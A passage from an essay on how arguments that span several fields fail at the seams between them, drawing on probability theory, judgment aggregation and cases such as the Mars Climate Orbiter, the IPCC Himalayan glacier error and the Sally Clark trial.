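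Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety analysis. It treated the Earth's long survival as evidence that high-energy collisions are safe. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if planet-destroying disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so on their analysis the original conclusion was right even though the argument for it was unsound.

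One objection to this use of the formula is that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability of a disaster as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt raises the estimate because nearly any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers an estimate of 99.9%. Specialists on a panel usually endorse claims they consider very likely, so the panel's overall confidence will normally need to come down.

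They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk becomes about one in ten million, because the 10% chance that they are right still accounts for most of the total.

### When multiplying misleads

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to less than 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single result cannot show that a 2% forecast was unreasonable, but critics thought the method itself was at fault. By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chances at about 75%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that this would require roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. The AI theorist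 Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who refuse to give such high numbers can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into more stages.

The nine-step calculation needs caution, because where one step ends and the next begins is partly a matter of taste. If an author splits a single 95% step into ten smaller ones, each must be about 99.5% likely for the total to stay the same. A reader who gives each of them 95% out of habit will end up with about 60% for the original step. The probabilities have to come from evidence about the particular steps, and smaller steps should usually get higher probabilities. The limit of 0.55 and the product of 0.63 both assume 95% for every step, so they are only as reliable as that assumption.

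A stronger objection concerns arguments whose parts are alternatives. Suppose a study in rats, an experiment on human cells and a set of patient records each suggest that a drug damages the kidneys. A doctor who starts at even odds would move to a probability of 80%, or odds of four to one, after seeing any one of them alone. If the three are independent of each other both when the drug damages kidneys and when it doesn't, the doctor should multiply the odds, which gives 64 to one, or a probability of about 98%. Multiplying the three probabilities instead gives 0.51, which is roughly where the doctor started.

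The objection succeeds here because the conclusion does not need all three lines to be good. The same holds for whole arguments. If three independent nine-step arguments support the same conclusion and each has a 63% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.37^3, or about 95%.

That result depends on the arguments being truly separate. Suppose that all three use the same rule for estimating how much of the drug reaches the kidneys. If the rule has a 95% chance of holding, and the other eight steps of each argument are independent of it and of each other, the chance that at least one argument is sound drops to 91%. If the rule connects two disciplines and nobody has examined it, and its chance of holding is 80%, the figure is 77%. Adding more arguments that use the same rule would never raise the figure above 80%. Swanson's hypothesis linked fish oil to Raynaud's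 phenomenon in three separate ways, but all three links relied on the name "Raynaud's phenomenon", which covers two conditions.

A theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Ernest Adams adjusts the limit on uncertainty to account for backup premises. A premise's uncertainty counts in full if the conclusion requires that premise, by half if a second premise can replace it, and not at all if the conclusion never needed it. If an argument has one indispensable premise and two that can replace each other, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, the simple sum allows the conclusion an uncertainty of up to 0.15, while the weighted sum allows at most 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.025, or 0.10.

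Ord and colleagues recommend deliberately building in backups, and they praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing so. Its first argument was that, according to several physical theories, any black holes the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which current physics makes unlikely. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. But the same two physicists worked out all three arguments, so the chance that all three fail may be larger than the product of their separate chances of failing.

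The objection therefore means that we have to check how the parts fit together before multiplying their probabilities. In Millgram's example of a nuclear shielding recommendation, the physics, chemistry and engineering form a chain, and no part can replace another. Multiplication is the right way to find the chance that an argument like that is sound. The conclusion may still be more probable than that if other evidence supports it.

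### Two true statements about a drug

So far, each seam has been one more step with its own probability. Strong results on both sides of a seam don't make that step unnecessary, because A can strongly support B, and B can strongly support C, without A supporting C at all.

Separate endorsements of the parts may not support the whole, even when each endorsement is correct. Suppose that 100 patients have marker B in their blood, and 95 of them respond to a drug. The five who do not respond are the only ones with a genetic trait, A. A geneticist reports that every patient with trait A has marker B, and a pharmacologist reports that 95% of patients with marker B respond to the drug. Both reports are true, but a reader who combines them will wrongly expect patients with trait A to respond.

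In *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, Roche and Shogenji distinguish four senses in which evidence can support a hypothesis. It may raise the hypothesis's probability, leave that probability above some threshold for acceptance, do both, or lift the probability from below the threshold to above it. None of these senses is *transitive*, so even if A supports B and B supports C, A may not support C.

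The drug example fails in all four senses if we add 900 patients who have neither the trait nor the marker, of whom 90 respond. Now 10% of all patients have marker B, including everyone with trait A. Overall, 18.5% of patients respond, compared with 95% of those with the marker. With a threshold of 90%, trait A supports marker B in every sense, and marker B supports a response in every sense, but a patient with trait A has no chance of responding.

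Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives an even simpler case. Someone draws a card from a full deck. Learning that it is a heart makes it certain to be red, and learning that it is red raises the chance that it is a diamond from a quarter to a half, but learning that it is a heart lowers that chance to zero.

Tomoji Shogenji worked out when support in the first sense, raising a probability, does pass along. In *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003), he showed that it is enough for B to "screen off" A from C. This means that once it is known whether B is true, learning about A makes no further difference to the probability of C. The proof is short. Write R for a response to the drug. The probability of R given A is an average of its probabilities with and without B:

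P(R|A) = P(R|A and B)P(B|A) + P(R|A and not B)P(not B|A).

If B screens off A, then A can be dropped from the first factor of each product. Subtracting the overall probability of R, divided up in the same way, leaves

P(R|A) − P(R) = [P(R|B) − P(R|not B)] × [P(B|A) − P(B)].

If B screens off A, then both brackets are positive when A supports B and B supports R, so A supports R. Among the 1,000 patients, B does not screen off A. Of the patients with the marker, 95% respond, but none of those who also have trait A do. A hasty reader would expect 95% of patients with trait A to respond, because the brackets are 0.85 and 0.9, and adding their product of 0.765 to the overall response rate of 0.185 gives 0.95.

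Roche showed that a weaker condition is sufficient. Once we know whether B is true, learning A may raise the probability of C but must not lower it. In one of his examples, a reliable witness reports that a neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. The report (A) supports the claim that the car is a Ferrari (B), and also the claim that it is a sports car (C). Even if the witness is wrong about the make, the report still makes C more likely, because a car that someone took for a Ferrari is probably a sports car of some kind.

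Shogenji's condition usually holds when A is somebody's testimony and B is what that person testified to. Once we know that the chemist's measurement is right, the fact that the chemist reported it normally adds nothing. This gives some backing to Hardwig's chains of trust, in which one person takes a result on another's word, because support usually survives that kind of step. There is no general reason for the condition to hold in a step from one field's result to another's, so somebody has to ask whether the first field's cases are typical of those studied in the second. In the drug example, the geneticist knows which patients have trait A and the pharmacologist knows how patients with marker B respond, but neither reports the necessary fact that the trait blocks the drug.

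Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, proved that when B screens off A from C (A has no bearing on C once we know whether B is true), A supports C less than it supports B, on a wide range of measures of support. If support requires a high probability, A may not support C at all, even when A supports B and B supports C. Suppose A makes B 95% likely, B makes C 95% likely, and C has a 10% chance without B. C is then about 91% likely given A. Someone who accepts only claims that are more than 94% likely should accept B given A, and C given B, but not C given A.

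Evidence can support a claim without supporting what logically follows from it. Roche and Shogenji discuss a zoo visitor who sees what looks like a zebra. This supports the claim that the animal is a zebra, which entails that it is not a mule painted to look like one. But the visitor's view does nothing to rule out a painted mule, which would look exactly the same. The town council's two signed reports had the same weakness, since they would have read the same whether or not the seam held.

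### Three judges and a contract

Panels often settle disagreements by voting, which raises a separate problem. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract prohibited a certain act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract prohibit the act? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
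|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge has applied the law correctly to his or her own view of the facts. Yet a majority finds that each condition for liability is met, and a majority also finds that the defendant is not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes two ways to resolve this conflict. In the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on each condition and derive the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the verdict, so the defendant is not liable.

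In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List calls the general problem a "discursive dilemma" and illustrates it with a panel of scientists. They must decide whether particle pollution in a city exceeds 50 micrograms per cubic metre, whether pollution above that level would significantly increase residents' risk of respiratory disease, and whether residents face that increased risk. The first question requires air measurements, the second requires knowledge of human physiology, and the third requires both. If the scientists' opinions are divided as the judges' were, a majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

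Other voting rules do not remove the difficulty. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements on connected questions while meeting three conditions. The procedure must accept any consistent opinions members hold, give every member equal weight, and decide each question by the same rule, using only the opinions on that question. A group has to give up one of these conditions or leave some questions open.

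The premise-based procedure doesn't meet the third because it treats premises and conclusions differently, so the result depends on which claims count as premises. If the pollution panel votes on the first and third questions instead, it finds that pollution is above the limit and that residents face no significant extra risk, and has to infer that pollution at that level is harmless. If there are three premises and each of three members rejects a different one, every premise passes by two votes to one, and the panel accepts a conclusion that all three members think is false.

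### Specialists who vote on their own premises

List also describes a *distributed premise-based procedure*, in which a group divides into teams and each team votes only on the premise it specialises in. The group then derives the conclusion from the teams' results. An editor or an agency does something similar when it sends each part of an argument to the relevant experts.

When judges specialise, each premise gets fewer votes. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority is more reliable than a single voter if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Specialising therefore makes the verdict on a premise more reliable only if the specialists are accurate enough to make up for their smaller number.

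If nine generalists vote on each of three independent premises, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about any one premise 73% of the time and about all three 39% of the time. If the nine are instead specialists who are right 80% of the time, split into teams of three that each vote on one premise, each team's majority is right 90% of the time and the group gets all three premises right 72% of the time. The specialist teams do better than the generalists once each specialist is right slightly more than 66% of the time. List finds much the same for a group of 51, where raising each person's accuracy from 60% to about 67% is enough.

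Voting on the conclusion alone would be far worse at recognising a true conclusion than voting on each premise. A generalist who accepts each true premise 60% of the time, and accepts the conclusion only after accepting all three premises, will accept a true conclusion 0.6^3, or 22%, of the time. A majority of nine such generalists would accept it less than 3% of the time. The majority would also rarely accept a false conclusion, so the method might suit a group whose main concern is to avoid accepting one.

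These figures leave out the seams between the parts. Suppose the conclusion also depends on a seam that nobody judges and that holds 80% of the time, regardless of how the votes go.

| Who votes on each premise | All three premises judged correctly | And the seam holds |
|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Nine generalists | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Three specialists | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Eleven specialists | 0.97 | 0.77 |

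Adding specialists brings the last column closer to 0.80 but never past it. Specialising is still worthwhile in this example, because the three teams would get everything right 58% of the time, compared with 39% for the nine generalists, even if the generalists always noticed a broken seam. With three unexamined seams, though, the teams' figure would fall to 37%, slightly below the generalists' 39%.

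List's model leaves out the seam because it assumes that the conclusion is true exactly when all the premises are true, and that the group agrees on this. A court can often assume this because the law specifies what liability requires, but scientists have to discover how their premises bear on the conclusion. List notes in a footnote that the pollution panel does not quite fit the model, because its two premises do not always settle the conclusion. For example, if pollution is below the limit, residents might still face a higher risk for some other reason. The panel may have to strengthen its premises until they settle the conclusion.

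The assumption matters most when the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. The three teams would then accept all the premises, and so the conclusion, 72% of the time, or 97% of the time with eleven specialists on each team. Better specialists make this mistake more likely, because they are better at recognising that the premises are true. List borrows a condition for knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, that a knower would not believe the claim if it were false. A group that never checks whether its premises support its conclusion fails that condition whenever a fault in that step is what makes the conclusion false.

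Specialists also may not judge independently. If the three people on a team learned from the same textbook and always make the same mistakes, their three votes are worth one. Each premise is then judged correctly 80% of the time, and all three premises 51% of the time instead of 72%. When checkers tend to make the same mistakes, called *correlated errors*, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

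In the distributed procedure, nobody needs an opinion about the conclusion, which recalls Hardwig's suggestion that a community can know what none of its members knows. Dewitt (2012), in *Group Agency and Epistemic Dependency*, uses List and Pettit's account of groups to argue that nobody has to choose between the group and the individual. An individual can rely on a well-organised group just as a layman relies on an expert. By the figures above, however, the individual would be relying on a group that is right 58% of the time, even though each team's majority is right about 90% of the time.

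The obvious repair is to make the seam a fourth premise and find people to judge it. If three more specialists are each right about it 80% of the time, the group would get all four questions right 64% of the time. Such specialists may be hard to find, since the seam belongs to neither field. If the best available judges are each right only 70% of the time, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time, slightly less often than a group that assumes every seam holds. These judges would still be worth having where accepting a false conclusion does more harm than missing a true one, because they would catch 78% of the broken seams, while a group that assumes every seam holds would catch none.

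## What goes wrong where one field's result enters another?

A result that is correct in its own field can fail in another because the person who borrows it does not know its limits. Nguyen gives the example of a physical therapist who recommends rotating a broomstick overhead to treat stiff shoulders. The patient finds that the exercise helps and starts teaching it to friends. But it is meant for shoulders stiff from hunching over a laptop. It does nothing for shoulders stiff from a car accident, and it aggravates one rare kind of nerve impingement. The patient, unlike a therapist, does not know to ask about accidents and nerves.

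The accident and the nerve problem are defeaters of the therapist's advice, meaning circumstances in which otherwise good reasoning fails. *Ifs, Ands, and Buts* (Millgram 2019) argues that almost every argument outside pure deduction has defeaters, and that nobody can list them all. An ecologist might reason that the more often people introduce a foreign species, the more likely it is to establish itself. This inference fails for camels dropped into the Pacific, which would drown however often people tried. It also fails if people introduced some species more often because the first releases had already done well. Specialists learn in training which defeaters to look out for, and much of what they learn never gets written down.

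Millgram describes two specialists working together, one of whom borrows a result from the other. The borrower cannot tell what might be wrong with the result because he does not fully understand it, and the lender cannot tell because he does not really understand how the borrower is using it. Millgram accepts that long-term collaborators get better at catching problems, but he suspects that they overestimate their ability because they never hear about the problems they missed. When he asked software engineers, drug testers and investment managers what procedures they had for catching such problems, most said they had none, though he calls these surveys anecdotal.

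### Would clearer explanations help?

Nguyen thinks the obvious remedy, having the lender explain the result better, could make matters worse because it "offers the illusion of control". Someone who has followed an explanation understands why the argument works and is more confident about using it, but still cannot recognise the cases where it doesn't work. A patient who had learned how the exercise loosens the joint would probably teach it to more people, and would still not ask about nerves.

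Millgram's teaching has given him a similar doubt about explanation. If he presents a philosophical argument to a bright class and asks for objections, the students keep producing them until he moves on. But they lack the experience to tell which objections are serious, so they cannot decide whether the argument is safe to use.

Expertise in a neighbouring field may not protect people from error. In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Forest Mars (2026) proposes that experts are especially at risk when two fields share a vocabulary. Mars argues that a familiar term triggers their usual reasoning, which feels as reliable as it does in their own field, while novices find everything unfamiliar and work more carefully. The paper predicts that experts will do worse than novices on such problems, but it reports no new experiments.

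Nguyen's remedy is to limit what passes from one field to another. Suppose a team has developed a better blood test for dopamine. It could publish every detail and let zoologists and doctors adapt the method, but then something could go wrong at any step. Or it could run a laboratory that accepts samples collected in a prescribed way and returns only the dopamine level, with a list of qualifications. Users would then have to worry about defeaters only where the sample goes in and where the result comes out. Nguyen admits that this does not remove the problem, since a zoologist who wants to test gorillas might have to spend months with the developers learning how to adapt the test.

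His objection is strongest against explanations of how a result works. A warning such as "Do not do this after a car accident" is also an explanation, and it would have prevented the patient's mistake. But a lender can pass on only the conditions they think of, and which ones they think of depends on knowing how the borrower will use the result.

Some errors in cross-field arguments don't come from this difficulty. If a specialist checking only the part in their own field would have found the mistake, the remedy is to recruit that specialist. In the water case, a better chemist would not have helped, because the error arose where one field's result entered another. Real cases are often harder to classify than this one.

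### One number, two units

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two teams used different units for the same numbers. The orbiter controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to keep the wheels within their working range. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Spacecraft engineers on the ground calculated the size of each push and sent the figures to the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to the engineers' software, which gave the figures in pound-seconds. The navigators' software treated them as newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated every push by a factor of about 4.45, the number of newtons in a pound of force.

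The pushes were small, but there were 10 to 14 times as many as the navigators expected, because sunlight pressed unevenly on the orbiter's lopsided solar array. The navigators planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest. Later calculations put the closest approach at 57 kilometres, and the orbiter could not have survived below 80.

This looks like the town council's mistake, with correct figures on one side and a correct method on the other, except that this project had a written specification for the file that passed between the teams. The specification required newton-seconds, so one specialist could check the handoff alone. A programmer who compared the software with the specification would have found the error without knowing anything about navigation. Nobody made that comparison, and NASA's investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the software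 from end to end.

The orbiter's history also counts partly against Nguyen's advice to keep fields apart. A narrow interface leaves fewer places for a mistake to enter, but people need to know something about the other side to find a mistake that does. The navigators received a narrow, well-defined output and knew little about the machine that produced it. Within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, they could see that something was wrong with the figures, but not what. Most of the thrust was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, where their measurements could not detect it directly. The orbiter's own computer calculated the pushes in the correct units and transmitted the results, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch. The investigators recommended that the next mission's navigators receive more training about the spacecraft and meet regularly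 with its engineers.

### Results from a different population

A result can also fail when it is established for one group and applied to another. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an experimental antibody that stimulates immune cells by binding to a protein called CD28. Monkeys had tolerated a dose 500 times as large. The men became critically ill within hours, and all six suffered organ failure, but they survived. Researchers at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control later found a likely explanation. The immune cells that probably caused the reaction carry CD28 in humans but not in those monkeys.

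The monkey studies were right about monkeys, but applying them to humans required the further premise that the drug would meet the same target on the same cells, which was false. This is an example of how A can support B, and B can support C, without A supporting C. Better staffing would probably not have been enough to reveal this, since the crucial comparison between the two species came only after the trial.

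Such disasters are rare, but more than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical development fail, according to *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (Vasu, Doneva and Ineichen, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how often sound animal findings fail to hold in humans, because some drugs fail for commercial reasons and some animal studies are unreliable even about animals.

Vasu and colleagues interviewed 13 people in Switzerland who work with animal evidence and found no shared standard for judging it. Regulators looked for compliance with good laboratory practice, independent replication and detailed study reports. One professor of behavioural neurobiology would not read a paper if its tests seemed irrelevant to the human condition. A study can therefore meet a regulator's criteria for careful work and still fail the neurobiologist's test of relevance to patients.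 The interviewees were happy for AI tools to find studies and extract data, but more cautious about letting them interpret the evidence or judge its quality. An AI system that drafts a cross-field argument has to make those judgements whenever it uses an animal result as a premise about people.

### Uncertainty lost on the way

Suppose a chemist estimates that a town's water contains 8 micrograms per litre of a dissolved compound, and is 95% sure the true figure is between 4 and 12. A summary reports only the 8. A toxicologist who reads it, and knows that the compound becomes harmful at 10, will call the water safe. But if the chemist's errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 16% chance that the true figure is above 10. The summary gives the best estimate correctly but leaves out the range that the toxicologist needs to see this risk.

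The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern behind such losses in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The people who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy were well aware of its uncertainties. People who were committed to the missile programme but hadn't helped produce that knowledge were much more certain. Outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival technology were also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the *certainty trough*, because the middle group sits in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the source. Someone who borrows a result from another field usually belongs to this middle group, since they rely on the result but haven't worked closely enough with it to see its weaknesses.

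If MacKenzie is right, the borrower should go back and ask the producer. But the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, drawing on years of fieldwork among American climate modellers, reported in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that modellers were not always the best judges of their own models' weaknesses. Some had invested so much in the models that they found it hard to keep a critical distance, and some meteorologists who worked mainly with observations were more sceptical. Lahsen also questioned the division between producers and users, because a person who builds one component of a climate model, such as the ocean, is a user of the components for the atmosphere and the land.

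Lahsen's criticism shows that some uncertainty may already be missing before a result leaves its field, though it does not show that uncertainty is preserved when the result enters another. Someone borrowing the result may therefore also need to ask a critic who works with different evidence.

Climate science provides a documented case of overstated confidence. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies, reviewed the workings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Scientific American's *Shades of "Gray Literature"* reports that the review criticised IPCC authors for expressing high confidence in claims with little evidence behind them, such as the widely quoted statement that crop yields in Africa might fall by 50%. A reader from another field would have had no reason to treat "high confidence"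 in that claim differently from "high confidence" in a well-studied result.

### One source that looks like several

Readers can count the same evidence twice when it reaches them through different reports. If one report moves a reader from even odds to four to one, a second, independent report of the same strength should move the odds to 16 to one, but a report that only repeats the first should leave them at four to one. Repetition is hard to notice across fields because a reader who does not know the literature cannot tell that a news article, a charity's report and a scientist's statement have a common origin.

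The claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035 appeared in several sources that all led back to one glaciologist, Syed Iqbal Hasnain, who has since disowned it. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, traced it to a 1999 article by Mridula Chettri in *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. Chettri quoted a report by the International Commission for Snow and Ice and then, separately, Hasnain. But Hasnain was the report's only credited author, and the report contained nothing like the quotation. *New Scientist* published the 2035 date the same year after its own interview with Hasnain, and the environmental charity WWF cited *New Scientist* in 2005. Someone who found all these sources might have thought that a scientific commission, a glaciologist, a science magazine and a charity had independently agreed.

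### The Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

The IPCC divides its work among three groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change on people and nature, and Working Group III covers ways to limit it. The 2035 date appeared in the chapter on Asia in Working Group II's 2007 volume. The chapter rated the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner as "very high" if warming continued at the current rate. The next sentence forecast instead that their area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year.

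Those areas originally came from a paper by the Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov, which covered all glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the year as 2350. In Chettri's article, the forecast was for the Himalayas and the year was 2035. The Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000 square kilometres, so even the area that the IPCC expected to remain was three times their actual area.

The IPCC volume cited the WWF report, but Banerjee and Collins argue convincingly that the IPCC authors had copied from *Down to Earth*. The magazine and the IPCC volume made the same arithmetical error in a table of retreating glaciers. The Pindari glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year, but both tables gave 135 metres a year, which is 2,840 divided by 21. The WWF report had the correct figure.

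A glaciologist would have caught the error easily. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist at the University of Innsbruck and a lead author for Working Group I, said the Himalayas would have to warm by 18°C, and stay that warm, for the highest glaciers to melt. In MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010), he said the error would have come to light if even one of the many glaciologists in Working Group I had read the other group's volume carefully. Kaser also says he warned the IPCC about the paragraph in 2006, before publication. The IPCC already had the relevant knowledge, because Working Group I's own volume included a detailed and accurate account of glacier melt.

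By the staffing test, this was mainly a staffing failure. The claim was entirely about glaciers, and no one needed to know its effects on people to see that it was false. The boundary between the fields still helps to explain the failure. A chapter about Asia needed a premise from physical science and took it from a magazine, when its writers could have asked the colleagues responsible for that science.

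Several reviewers did object to the claim, so finding the right reviewers would not have been enough. The IPCC's records disprove MIT Technology Review's report that the claim went unchallenged during review. Six experts read the first draft of the section and made no critical comments. On the second draft, the ecologist David Saltz spotted the contradiction between the two sentences, which took no knowledge of glaciology: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors noted that they had missed the point, but did not change the text. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed them to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalayas were growing. They replied that they could not get hold of the papers, though other IPCC authors had cited at least one of them. The governments of Japan and India also questioned the forecast. Banerjee and Collins found that the authors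 said they had made revisions in response to eight comments on the section, but in five of those cases the final text had not changed.

The InterAcademy Council's committee reached much the same conclusion in 2010. The authors had not considered thoughtful comments carefully, the review editors had not made them do so, and nobody had properly evaluated the unpublished sources. The committee's chair, the economist Harold Shapiro, suspected that the number of comments had overwhelmed people. The IPCC had received some 90,000 on the whole assessment, including 1,553 on the chapter on Asia. The committee wanted review editors to identify the most important objections and authors to answer those in detail. It also noted that the best reviewers for a chapter may be people who wrote another group's report.

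In 2010 and 2011 the IPCC tightened its rules on unpublished sources, so that newspapers and magazines no longer generally count as valid. It also set up an executive committee and adopted a procedure for correcting errors in published reports. These reforms deal with bad sources and slow corrections. The review committee also addressed the boundary between the groups by suggesting more time between the volumes, so that the impacts group could use the finished volume on physical science. The gap between the first and second volumes grew from about two months in 2007 to six months in the next assessment.

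According to Scientific American, critics had identified three explicit errors in more than 4,000 pages, so the process was not generally careless. But an argument drafted by an AI system in an afternoon will not have the thousands of expert readers that those pages had.

### A premise that belongs to nobody

Sometimes an argument needs a premise that neither field regards as its own, and each group of specialists assumes that the other has dealt with it. This also happens outside science, as it did when several organisations worked on the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One such premise did serious damage in the trial of Sally Clark.

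Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher in December 1996 at 11 weeks and Harry in January 1998 at eight weeks. In November 1999 a jury convicted her, by ten to two, of murdering both. Nobody had witnessed any violence, and the case rested on medical evidence that the experts disputed. Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician who testified for the prosecution, also told the jury how unlikely it was that two babies in such a family would die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the name for sudden infant deaths that remain unexplained.

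In *Convicted on Statistics?*, Scheurer traces Meadow's number to a large British study that estimated the risk of SIDS for families with different characteristics. For families like the Clarks, with no smoker, at least one wage earner and a mother over 26, the estimated risk was one in 8,543. Meadow multiplied 8,543 by itself to get one in 73 million, and said two such deaths would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He compared it to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National horse race and winning four years running.

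Squaring the risk is correct only if a first death in a family does not change the chance of a second. If one death made another ten times as likely, the chance of both would be about one in 7.3 million. After the trial, an article in the *British Medical Journal* used other studies to suggest that a second SIDS death in the same family might happen in England about once every 18 months.

A doctor can easily take the independence of the deaths for a technicality of the calculation, while someone doing the calculation can take it for a medical fact supplied by the doctors, so it may go unchecked. The Royal Statistical Society's *Statement regarding statistical issues in the Sally Clark case* (2001) explained that the assumption needed evidence and that the trial had produced none. There were also strong reasons to think it false, since unknown genetic or environmental factors could make some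 families more vulnerable than others.

The researchers who estimated the risk warned that their figures "did not take account of possible familial incidence of factors" beyond the ones they had listed. Meadow was writing a preface to their report at the time, and he told the court that the report gave the figure of one in 73 million. The jury heard that figure without the warning that undermined it, although the warning was in the report he was citing.

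A single specialist would almost certainly have caught the squaring. Any competent statistician would have asked for evidence of independence, and the study's researchers might have too. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) described the case as one in which a medical expert made a serious statistical error, and Scheurer points out that no court would have let a statistician testify about haemorrhages. On that view, nobody at the trial was competent to judge one part of the argument.

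Recruiting a statistician would not have settled everything, however. Clark's lawyers brought in statistical experts for her first appeal, in 2000, but the judges took their evidence only in writing. The judges accepted that the figure should not have been presented to the jury as it was, but decided that it had been of "minimal significance" beside the "overwhelming" evidence of guilt. This required them to judge how jurors had combined a disputed statistic with disputed pathology, and neither statisticians nor pathologists are experts on that.

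People also misinterpreted the figure. Even if one in 73 million had been the right probability of two SIDS deaths, it was not the probability that Clark was innocent. Two murders by a mother are also extremely rare, so the court needed to compare the two explanations. The statistician Philip Dawid, who prepared an expert statement for the appeal, applied Meadow's method to the statistics on infant murder. According to Scheurer, this gave about one in 2.15 billion for two murders in one family. If both numbers were right, two natural deaths would have been about 29 times as likely as two murders. But Dawid was showing what Meadow's method implied, and his figure depends on the same unsupported squaring.

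Scheurer prefers an estimate from a witness at an earlier hearing, who had studied second unexpected deaths within families. About a third of these deaths were SIDS, a third had a natural cause that doctors had missed, and a third involved abuse. Scheurer takes this to mean a two-in-three chance of innocence. Yet Scheurer also objects to applying a group's average to one family, and that objection counts against this figure too. Dawid (2004) later remarked that influential views on both sides of the case rested on dubious statistics.

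A statistician who compared SIDS with murder would also have had to get the list of possible explanations from doctors, and that list was incomplete. Tests on Harry's blood, tissue and spinal fluid had produced results that neither side's lawyers knew about. When medical experts eventually saw them, some thought that Harry might have died of an infection. Meadow's figure covered only unexplained deaths, so it had no bearing on that possibility, but a juror who heard "SIDS" could easily have taken it to mean any natural death. A microbiologist who saw the results could have raised the possibility of infection, and a statistician could have explained what the figure left out. But only someone who knew about both the results and the figure could have seen that the results made the figure largely irrelevant.

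The evidence about the two deaths was also less separate than it looked. As the Court of Appeal explained in *Clark, R v* (2003), the pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection. He changed his mind only when he went back to the photographs and slides after concluding that Harry's death was unnatural. The prosecution then presented the two deaths as supporting each other and listed seven similarities between them. The judges thought only two of these, the signs of earlier abuse and of recent injury, could point to guilt, and only if the jury accepted the evidence for them. To the extent that Williams's view of Harry's death had shaped his new view of Christopher's, the jury was counting some of the same evidence twice.

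The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in January 2003, mainly because of the undisclosed test results. Because Harry might have died naturally, it was no longer safe to conclude that Christopher had not. The judges did not need to rule fully on the statistics, but according to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, they thought the appeal would probably have succeeded on the figure alone.

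## Do panels of specialists examine the steps between their fields?

In List's voting model, each specialist judges one premise and nobody discusses how the premises fit together. Real panels often meet, so their members have a chance to discuss this. In the water case, for instance, the chemist and the toxicologist could have asked each other what their numbers meant.

Research on mixed groups suggests that people often fail to ask about the steps between their fields, but the evidence is indirect. Psychologists have measured which option a group chooses, and sociologists have interviewed members of funding panels about how they reached their decisions. These researchers did not plant a false step between two fields and count how many panels found it.

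### Facts that only one member knows

In a *hidden-profile* experiment, each member of a group holds part of the evidence, and the group can find the best answer only by combining the parts. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes, such as hobbies, grades and opinions on dormitory rules, which other students had rated as good, neutral or bad. Candidate A was the best on the full evidence, with eight good attributes, four neutral and four bad, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

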